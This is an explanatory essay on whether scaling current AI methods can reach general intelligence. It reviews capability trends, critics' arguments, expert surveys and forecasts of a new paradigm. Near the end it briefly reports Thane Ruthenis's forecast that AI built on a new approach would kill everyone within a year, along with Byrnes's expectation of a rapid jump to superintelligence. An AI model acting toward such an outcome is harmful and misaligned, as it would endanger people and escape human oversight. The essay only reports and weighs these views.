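Outsiders can't check much of METR's case, because the public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, at Anthropic's hands. METR also drew on interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff, which it calls hard to interpret. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. That fits Epoch's public record, in which the frontier has risen at a steady rate since 2024, although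 Anthropic's fastest gains include models it hasn't released.

Naam's findings and METR's can both be right. METR's claim is about well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and somebody can score the result, while the work at OpenAI and Google includes vague requests and unfinished ideas. Models could be improving quickly at well-specified tasks and slowly at vaguer work. If progress levelled off only on the vaguer work, it would hardly show in the Capabilities Index, but it would matter a great deal for general intelligence.

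### What is the climb due to?

Rising scores don't by themselves support the claim that scaling is enough, because developers have done more than enlarge their models and training data. Since September 2024 they have also sold models that are trained with reinforcement learning to reason and that use more computation on each answer.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that this change mattered a lot. The record among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. The last model without reasoning training, GPT-4.5, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1's score two months earlier. If the slower trend had continued, the record would have been about 145 in September 2026, a level that reasoning models reached in spring 2025. This extrapolation is rough, because Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and nobody knows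 what developers would have achieved if they had put all their effort into the older method.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the same pretrained network that underlies its V3 model. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. That 6.6-point gain required no larger network or new round of pretraining, and it is about as much as the older method gained in a year. R1 also writes out much longer reasoning before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra computation used in answering.

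More thinking time doesn't seem to explain the latest gains. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Researchers often convert gains from computation and gains from better methods into "effective compute" so that they can compare the two. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines growth in effective compute as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computation to match a new model with the old model's methods, given about three months to adapt those methods. If a new model uses twice the computation, and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

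The NanoGPT speedrun isolates the contribution of methods unusually well. In this public contest, volunteers train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. Each improvement cut the time by about 4% on average. METR estimates that people worked roughly 16 hours for every 1% of speed-up, mostly on ideas that failed. Many small engineering improvements can therefore add up to a large gain, but some of the tricks may not work on models thousands of times larger.

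Estimates of efficiency gains for language models in general vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Mertens and colleagues' analysis implies about 2.3 times a year for general technical progress at the frontier, but about five times a year for small models at major developers.

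Part of this spread arises because the effects of computation and better methods are hard to separate. Epoch AI estimates each one's contribution statistically, by comparing the rise in its index with the computation used for each model. But both have improved over the same years, so quite different estimates can fit the data about equally well. Some methods also help more at larger scale, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM, so dividing the gains between method and computation is partly arbitrary. The estimates by Ho and by Mertens also mainly concern pretraining, so they largely leave out reinforcement learning, which may have been the biggest change.

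The causes of the most recent gains are in dispute. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos might have improved so much because of an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic can't sustain. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the company's acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's claim and the economists' finding are compatible, since a laboratory can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

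The evidence is stronger for continued progress than for the claim that scaling alone is enough. The gains since 2024 depended on a new training method, which developers then scaled up. But they found it without giving up transformers, pretraining or gradient descent, so there is also little evidence that further progress required starting over.

It is less clear who will find the next improvements. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up NanoGPT training, starting from a version that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no verified improvement. The newer GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought many of the models' ideas were unoriginal.

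## What do critics say current architectures cannot learn, and does the evidence bear them out?

AI systems have kept improving on most measures, but several prominent researchers argue that they lack something general intelligence requires. When a critic says that a network can't learn some ability, this may mean that no amount of training would produce it, that further progress would take rapidly increasing resources, or that the system lacks a component engineers could add. Critics rarely say which they mean, so we have to infer it from the mechanism they describe.

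### Mistakes that add up

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which it chooses the next. In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun argued that this makes long answers hopeless. Suppose every token has the same chance e of taking the answer off course, and that an answer never gets back on course. The chance that it is still right after n tokens is

P = (1 − e)^n

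With an error rate of 1%, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%, after 100 tokens, and about 0.004% after 1,000.

The arithmetic is right, but models can correct themselves. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance, c, of noticing and fixing the mistake at each token. It is then on course for a share c/(c + e) of a long text, which is 0.10/0.11, or 91%, however long the text gets. Reasoning models often check and revise their work before they answer. Some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, are permanent and still accumulate.

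The error rate can also fall. If a model could never recover from a mistake, half of its answers would still be right after about 0.69/e tokens, where e is the error rate per token. That is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%. Developers would have to halve the error rate to double the length, so even under LeCun's assumptions, correct answers could keep getting longer, though each doubling would take substantial effort.

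Results on long tasks partly support him. In 2025 Toby Ord found that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person, so failures do accumulate as tasks get longer. But if Ord's model holds throughout, the growth in METR's time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 means the failure rate per minute fell by a factor of about 180 in three years.

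### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Writing more tokens creates more chances for error, but it also lets a transformer solve problems it couldn't solve in one pass. In papers from 2023 and 2024, the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved results about what transformers can compute in one pass and what they can compute by writing more tokens.

Each layer of a transformer processes all the tokens at once and passes its results to the next layer, so a model with 100 layers performs the same number of sequential steps on ten tokens as on ten thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve these problems using gates that check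 whether enough of their inputs are on.

Suppose somebody rearranges five cups many times and we want to know where each cup ends up. Nobody has found a fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size that solves this for every number of rearrangements, and most theorists believe none exists. If they are right, any transformer that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps will fail when there are enough rearrangements.

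But that length could be enormous. A network can combine the first rearrangement with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 rearrangements take 10 rounds and a million take 20. A network with dozens of layers could have room for that. The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and it doesn't rule out good answers for lists of the lengths people are likely to write.

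Writing out intermediate steps raises the theoretical limit too. If the model writes down the positions of the cups after each rearrangement, the next step needs only the latest positions and one new rearrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can solve the cup problem and all others that need only a fixed amount of memory. If the number of steps grows polynomially with the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Both proofs require a small change to how the layers normalise their numbers.

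If theorists are right about TC⁰, this is a hard limit for a transformer that must answer immediately. Current methods avoid it by letting the model write intermediate text before it answers. But the proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them, as the parity task showed.

### Does text describe the world well enough?

LeCun's other main argument is about data. He has often compared a language model's training text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, the child has received

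16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much as the text used to train a large language model. People would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. LeCun concludes that models need to learn from sight and action, because text leaves out most of what a child knows about objects.

Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, though. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a page of text can summarise years of observation. Children born blind also become intelligent, though they do learn by touching and moving things.

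LeCun has previously underestimated what models can learn from text. In a 2022 interview, he gave the example of an object on a table that moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models could answer such questions within about a year.

LeCun's proposed alternative, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), compresses what it observes into a more abstract summary and predicts that summary instead of every word or pixel. A model of falling leaves, for example, could represent the direction of the wind without predicting where each leaf lands. The publication Transformer reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, learned to move particular objects on command although it had never seen them before. LeCun and his colleagues also want a second system that acts, learns from the consequences, and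 uses the world model to test plans before carrying them out.

So far, V-JEPA 2's planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Because the model is also built from transformers and trained by gradient descent, its success would be evidence for using a different objective and different data, not that transformers had reached their limit.

Language models can also build some kind of world model. The Othello model mentioned earlier kept track of the board, although it was trained only on lists of moves. GPT-6 Astra made a more explicit model while playing the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. In one game, according to ARC Prize posts reproduced in Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, it wrote down the current level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of the mechanisms, and worked out which control did what. But that game is a small world with exact rules, so the result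 doesn't show that the same system could learn to fold laundry or cross a busy street. LeCun's argument is therefore best read as a claim that language models lack data from the physical world and a way to plan with them.

### Skill on familiar problems and adaptation to new ones

François Chollet, the engineer who created the ARC tests, makes a broader criticism in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which works well for inputs that lie between its training examples but is frozen after training. On a new problem, the network can only retrieve and blend the small programs it has stored, and can't write a new one. Chollet calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with the extreme generalisation of people, who need little or no new data to handle situations they have never met.

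He gives the example of landing a rocket on the Moon. A network trained by trial and error might need tens of thousands or even millions of launches. People worked out the laws of motion, calculated a path, and needed only a few launches.

Chollet also lists failures that suggest memorisation. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the familiar trick question compares one kilo of each. He also reports that leading models added numbers correctly only about 70% of the time unless they could run a program. Addition is well within TC⁰, so the architecture can't be the cause of that failure. Training produced an unreliable method although a reliable one was available, much as it produced a fractured network for the skull.

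Chollet built a test, whereas many critics only list failures, which developers can fix one by one. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, and published the first set of ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so stored answers are little help.

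Results on the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark supported his view for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in scale. But in late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason in writing through reinforcement learning, scored 75.7%. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier models couldn't.

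ARC-AGI-2 combined several rules in one puzzle, and ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with the small games described earlier. Both set the models back to nearly zero:

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Best verified result | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
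| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Each drop is evidence for Chollet's view. By March 2026 models could solve most of ARC-AGI-2, yet this hardly helped them in an unfamiliar game that most people can work out. A comparison from September 2026 also supports his distinction between skill and adaptation. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, got the same overall score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on knowledge, programming and reading. But on ARC-AGI-3, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

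But the recoveries are evidence against the claim that curve fitting makes adaptation impossible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. That run cost $26,000. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter and beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. Chollet designed the test to measure how quickly a system learns something new, so this is a better result than a high score on an exam.

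Developers can still practice for the test. Its final games are hidden, but a model can be trained on the public ones and on thousands of imitations. That would teach it how such games usually work, though not the rules of a particular one. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, also says a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games are closed and the same action always has the same effect.

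Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet considers progress twice as fast as he predicted and now expects general intelligence sooner. In his textbook, he writes that scaling brought no progress on adaptation because the problem is inherent to fitting curves by gradient descent. The results for models without reasoning training fit his claim about scaling fairly well. But o3 and its successors did make progress on adaptation, and their weights were still fitted to data by gradient descent, so the problem doesn't seem inherent to that method. Developers made this progress by training models to construct a solution while they work and by letting them keep notes.

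### Beyond the training examples

Gary Marcus has made a related argument since 1998. In his post *Breaking news: Scaling will never get us to AGI*, he argues that networks generalise to cases near their training examples but have great trouble with cases further away.

His early work includes a simple demonstration. A network with four inputs and four outputs has to copy binary numbers, but all its training numbers are even, so the last digit is always 0. It learns to copy 0110 and 1010. People who see these examples assume that 1111 should give 1111, but the network outputs 1110.

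We can see why from the training rule. In a simple network, the slope for a weight is the error at its output multiplied by the value at its input. The last input is always 0, so the slope for every weight that leaves it is also 0, and those weights never change. The network also learns that the last output should always be 0. Training on more even numbers can't fix this, because they never show what the output should be when the last input is 1.

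Marcus found a hard limit, but it applies only to that combination of network and data. A single odd number in the training set would start to change the weights. A network that used the same weights for every position could apply what it had learned about the first three digits to the last. Transformers share most of their weights across positions, which is one reason they can copy strings they have never seen.

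Marcus's later evidence concerns how much data models need. In 2024 Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues found that models trained on pictures and text needed exponentially more examples of a concept for each equal gain in accuracy. If ten times as many examples add 10 percentage points, then going from 40% to 80% takes 10,000 times as many. Any model that learned this way would continue to have trouble with rare things. The finding supports Marcus's claims that data will run short and that unusual cases will keep causing trouble, but it doesn't support the "never" in his title, because accuracy kept improving with more examples.

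One of his examples, driverless cars, is now outdated. The post said they were still just demonstrations because of such unusual cases. By July 2026, according to Transformer, Waymo's cars had travelled more than 200 million miles. Rare cases still cause strange mistakes, such as driving in circles, but they haven't prevented a useful service.

New mathematics is a harder test of the claim, because a model can't copy a proof that hasn't been written yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, from November 2026, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was 17.4 million lines long until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If the report is right, a current system has contributed to a proof far beyond any example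 in its training data.

Marcus could reply that the proof combines known techniques and so still lies in the space between training examples. That might be true, but then most human mathematics would lie there too. No result could count against his claim unless he says in advance where that space ends.

He makes a clearer prediction about GPT-6 Astra. In his September post he calls it impressive, and expects it to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Naam's figures on real research tasks are consistent with this. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for general intelligence he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

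Marcus also says the ARC result vindicates him. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbols and rules, and Astra's notes consist of them. He is right that symbols helped, but no engineer built a separate symbolic part into the transformer for this purpose. The model wrote the symbols as ordinary text, so they came from the method he expected to fail. As he says, the main open question is how robust this ability is.

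### Frozen weights and learning on the job

A new employee is often slow in the first week and much better after a year, but a language model's weights stay the same however long somebody uses it. Anything it learns from a user has to stay in its context (the text it can read at one time) or in notes outside the model.

Steven Byrnes thinks this sort of learning separates people from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he points out that a person who wants to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot can just start, and will improve quickly within hours, without anyone running a research project to adapt their brain first. He compares current AI to people who could do some of the work of founding a company but needed angels to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the project on course.

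Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. The genome that specifies the brain contains less than a gigabyte of data, yet brains of the same basic design have learned farming, physics and rocketry, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He infers that a fairly simple learning algorithm can do all this and that language models don't have it.

The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but it isn't evidence of what transformers can't do. Byrnes still predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, even if developers add other kinds of data, more reinforcement learning or better software around them. He states this as a belief, without arguing for it there, and accepts that he could be wrong. He would consider himself refuted if an AI planned a company, founded it, and built it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without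 human help.

Richard Sutton has a similar objection, which surprised many people because he wrote "The Bitter Lesson", the 2019 essay that supporters of scaling quote most often. He argued there that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge. In a September 2025 interview, he said that language models rely heavily on human knowledge because they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas animals predict what will happen and learn from what actually does.

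Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a mathematical account of such learning in the 1980s. Called temporal difference learning, it adjusts a prediction as soon as a better one becomes available:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the predicted total from situation s onwards, r is what the learner receives on the way to the next situation s′, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a driver expects a trip to take 30 minutes. After 10 minutes she meets roadworks and expects 35 more, for a new total of 45. With α = 0.1, her prediction for the next trip rises from 30 to 31.5 minutes before she arrives. A language model in use could record the delay in its notes, but its weights would not change.

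Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton's objection, because it gives a model goals and feedback on whether it reached them. But this training happens in the laboratory, on tasks the developer has chosen. A model that makes an unusual mistake at a hospital doesn't learn from it unless somebody collects the case and trains the model on it.

Developers also can't simply leave training switched on. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The networks had become worse at learning new tasks, besides forgetting old ones, which is an unusually literal case of weights getting stuck. When the researchers kept resetting a small number of the least useful units to random values, the networks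 kept learning.

Forgetting is the other difficulty. Abdi and colleagues saw it when they trained language models by evolution, and Lehman and Stanley saw it in the skull networks. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported progress with a method that uses a model as its own teacher. They put a worked example into the model's context, recorded how its answers changed, and trained the same model to answer that way without the example. The model learned several skills in sequence and forgot much less than with ordinary training. The experiments covered only a handful of skills, far short of years of work.

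Notes may be enough for many jobs. Astra's weights were the same for both of its ARC-AGI-3 scores, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the entire gap between them to how much of its reasoning it could keep. But a game takes far less time than a career. A model that can hold a million tokens and reads and writes 50 per second would fill its context in less than six hours, and must then summarise or discard some of it.

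Continual learning is thus the best-supported example of a missing component. Its absence would explain GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory, and high scores on short tests don't show that later models have better long-term memory. Byrnes may be right that continual learning requires a different learning algorithm, but experiments suggest that smaller changes help, and nobody has shown that such changes can't be enough.

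### Learning too little from each example

Even a model that kept learning would be of limited use if it needed a million examples to learn each new thing. Ilya Sutskever considers this the central problem, and said in a November 2025 interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks current models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every known problem and create many more for training. This could explain why a model can win programming contests but introduce a new bug while fixing one that a user reported.

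Older systems needed even more practice. Sublime (2024) calculates in *The AI Race* that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played 196 million games against itself. At two hours per game, that would take a person almost 45,000 years. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, trained for the equivalent of 200 years. At first it could play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps from its training, whereas a human beginner who switches sides can still play, though badly.

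There is a similar gap in driving. The Transformer article's writer passed a driving test after 50 hours of practice, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far, plus billions of miles in simulation. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and because Waymo has to be much safer than a new driver. Still, these reasons can hardly account for the whole difference.

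Pretraining can serve the same purpose as those sixteen years. It is very inefficient, but a developer does it once, and the model can then learn many new tasks from a few examples. Astra learned the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people needed, so a system that learns slowly in training can still learn quickly in use. Sutskever's argument depends on how far this fast learning extends, and short games with fixed rules are an easy test of it.

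Sutskever expects current methods to keep improving for a while and then gradually stall, without becoming the kind of system he has in mind. In his view, progress will be expensive and will eventually require a principle of learning that is still missing. The strongest support for this view is the gap between test results and usefulness at work, and a fair test of it is whether that gap shrinks. By Naam's figures, the gap at OpenAI was still growing in October 2026.

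### What surveys and panels of experts expect

Many researchers share these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a March 2025 report written by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. When asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would yield general intelligence, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

The survey is a useful record of opinion, but we shouldn't treat it as a forecast by the people who build the largest models. About 20% of respondents were students, 67% worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. According to The Decoder, 53% were from North America. Respondents also volunteered, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

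The question was also vague. Some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean larger models and more text, while others may have included reasoning and tools. TechSpot describes it as a question about adding computing power and data. Someone could answer "unlikely" because they accept LeCun's, Chollet's or Sutskever's argument, or because they expect the money to run out. Everyone answered before the results in the ARC table, which changed the mind of one of the best-known sceptics about how soon general intelligence will arrive.

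The newest expert assessment, published on 10 November 2026, is the third report of AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel to review the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which includes Sara Hooker and Peter Norvig. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports the panel's view that new high-quality data are running short and that computation for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

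That headline makes the report sound closer to the critics than it is. Shortages of data and money make further progress harder, but they don't show that transformers are unable to learn anything in particular. Current methods also already give models more time to reason. Another Stanford publication from the same year, HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), says that AI capability is accelerating rather than levelling off. The two reports are compatible, since performance can rise quickly while the original way of raising it gets harder.

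The AI100 panel expects progress to remain hard to predict despite the constraints. According to Smith's (2026) summary of its conclusions, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, few people foresaw in 2021 where AI would be today, and the next five years should be just as surprising if the present pace continues.

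## If current methods level off, how would the field move on, and how soon?

If scaling stopped improving results, AI laboratories could start again with a different design, but they might not do it quickly. AI researchers have already spent decades on one family of methods while most of the ideas behind a better one were available.

### Why good ideas can wait for decades

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives one reason for such delays. A research idea can succeed because it suits the available computers and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

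Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for about thirty years. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation and the convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition. But the processors of the time executed instructions one at a time and fetched data through a single narrow channel. Training a network with many layers wasn't practical on them, because it takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, most of which need to run in parallel to finish in a reasonable time. Rule-based AI ran well on the same machines, and its main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited it too.

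Manufacturers designed graphics processors (GPUs) to do many simple calculations at once for video games, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker worries that the next good idea will be even harder to test fairly, because chip makers now design their products for the multiplications that current networks need. Capsule networks, a design meant to capture how the parts of an object fit together, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on these specialised chips. In 2020 a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that already have customers.

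Sara Hooker acknowledges in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that nobody can rerun history with different chips, and capsule networks might have disappointed on any hardware. She also saw signs of diminishing returns from larger networks and thought their cost was becoming painfully obvious, with GPT-3 taking an estimated $12 million to train. Scaling kept producing large gains for years afterward. The hardware lottery can therefore explain why alternatives get little testing, but it doesn't show that the winning approach is near its limit.

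Even on suitable chips, a small trial can mislead. Suppose that the part of the loss scaling can remove is 1 for the established method in a small experiment, and halves with every hundredfold increase in computation. A rival starts at 2 but halves with every tenfold increase:

| Computation | Established method | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A laboratory that compared both methods in the small experiment would reject the better one. To discover the mistake, it would have to pay for a large run without a scaling law to predict the result. The blogger Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that OpenAI spent at least $500 million on each major training run of Orion, the model it released as GPT-4.5. Few companies would risk that much on a method that had just done worse in a small test.

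### Three times the field did move

The change to deep learning shows how researchers can get through a period of worse results that would stop natural selection. For years neural networks did worse than other methods at most tasks, but a minority of researchers kept working on them because they expected them to eventually do better. Later, only a minority bet on scaling up those networks. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as calling that early conviction "incredibly unpopular".

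The transformer was a smaller change. Its inventors gave up recurrence, or reading a text one token at a time, which most language networks then relied on. But they borrowed attention from translation networks of about 2014 and the shortcuts between layers from image classifiers, combining separate lines in a way that breeders can't.

The reasoning models of 2024 kept the transformer and pretraining and added reinforcement learning. By then, pretraining alone was already yielding smaller gains. According to Dubach, OpenAI's Orion model reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training and gained relatively little from the rest. When OpenAI released Orion in February 2025, the company's reasoning model o1 was already ahead. In this case, almost no time passed between one method slowing down and another taking over.

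These cases are all successes. Better methods that nobody has tried don't appear in the field's history, so we can't tell from these cases how often researchers miss one.

### How long until the next big idea?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disputes the claim that general intelligence must be far away because it needs a "new paradigm." He accepts for the sake of argument that it needs one, and uses this history to forecast how long a new paradigm would take.

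He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. Suppose the gap between a breakthrough and its next equal lasts T years altogether, and that we are at a random moment within it. If t years have passed, the share t/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. We will wait more than x further years only if T is greater than t + x, which means that the share is below t/(t + x). So

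chance of waiting more than x further years = t / (t + x)

When Alexander wrote in May 2026, nine years had passed since the transformer. The chance of waiting more than nine further years for an equally important idea is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of such an idea within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. He points out that people who expect language models to be enough think general intelligence will arrive at about those early dates, three to five years away.

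The answer depends heavily on which past breakthrough the missing idea has to match. Applying the formula to other entries on Alexander's list gives very different waits:

| The missing idea is as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | Median wait | 10% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in writing (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
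| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

Alexander rules out the last row because the human brain is itself a neural network, so he expects general intelligence to use one too. That is reasonable, but a sceptic could reply that a new idea might still use neural networks and be as hard to find as they were. The list was also written with hindsight about which ideas mattered. In 2018, few people would have called the transformer a turning point on the scale of deep learning.

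It's also unclear whether research follows this rule. In 2009, 42 years after multi-layer networks, the rule would have given a median wait of 42 more years for the next entry on the list, but that entry came in 2010. The rule allows such a wide range of waits that one miss can't refute it, which also makes it hard to test.

A different assumption is that breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate, so that the time already spent waiting makes no difference. With one every nine years on average,

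chance of waiting more than x further years = e^(−x/9)

The chance of a breakthrough is then 25% within 2.6 years and 50% within 6.2. The 2.6-year figure is almost the same as Alexander's, but the chance of waiting more than 81 years falls from 10% to about 0.01%. His claim about the next few years therefore depends little on Lindy's Law and more on the assumption that one breakthrough is enough. At this constant rate, the chance of one breakthrough within five years is 43%, but the chance of two is 11%.

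The easiest ideas may also be gone. Alexander answers that fields attract more researchers as they mature, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant. He adds that AI has attracted researchers unusually fast. He also expects AI systems to speed up the search, so he treats his figures as an upper bound. But even under his rule, the wait has a 50% chance of being longer than the median, and he doesn't measure how much harder ideas are becoming to find.

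### From the idea to a working system

A new idea still has to become a useful product. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. A laboratory that liked a new method in 2030 could immediately train a very large model with it.

The reasoning models are evidence for his view, since DeepSeek released R1 about a month after o1's full release. But these models used the same chips and the same kind of network as earlier ones. If the next method suits current hardware, its developers could move almost as quickly. If it runs as badly on GPUs as capsule networks did, they would face the delay that Hooker describes, and most of today's data centres would help little. Learning from sight and action would also require large amounts of data from cameras and robots, which take time to collect.

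Alexander expects laboratories to ignore rival methods as long as scaling works. He predicts that if scaling fails, there will be a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, and then progress will resume where it stopped, at about the same rate. A laboratory that explores only when its current method stops improving behaves much like a local search that restarts when it gets stuck. This can work well if one of the waiting proposals is good, but there can be a long delay if that proposal also needs something nobody has built yet, as happened with neural networks.

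### A slower wait and a sudden jump

In early 2025, Thane Ruthenis made a more pessimistic forecast for current methods in *A Bear Case*. He expected language models to become very useful tools but thought that none of the known ways of improving them would reach general intelligence. He expected somebody to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. His rough guess was 5 to 15 years, because he didn't think many big insights were missing. He thought the new approach might be a slight change to the transformer or something entirely different. He expected AI built with it to kill everyone within a year unless something prevented that.

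Some of Ruthenis's predictions can now be tested. He thought GPT-5 would be a smaller improvement on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been on GPT-4. On Epoch AI's index, the two steps were 12.4 and 11.4 points, and the later one took about a quarter of the time. Ruthenis said in advance that he would regard such gains as meaningless, so this result won't persuade him, and it is unclear what evidence would.

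Mathematics is a better test, because he named it himself. He predicted that models would not "solve" mathematics, and wrote that if they did, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. Claude reportedly helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which would fall short of solving mathematics but go well beyond what he expected of a tool. His claim that reinforcement learning won't carry over to work that is hard to check has held up better, given the slow progress on real research tasks at OpenAI.

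Steven Byrnes also expects a new method, and in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) he guesses that general intelligence is "probably 5–25 years" away. He thinks the new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, far exceeding human ability in nearly every field. That progress might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and training might need only one gaming GPU.

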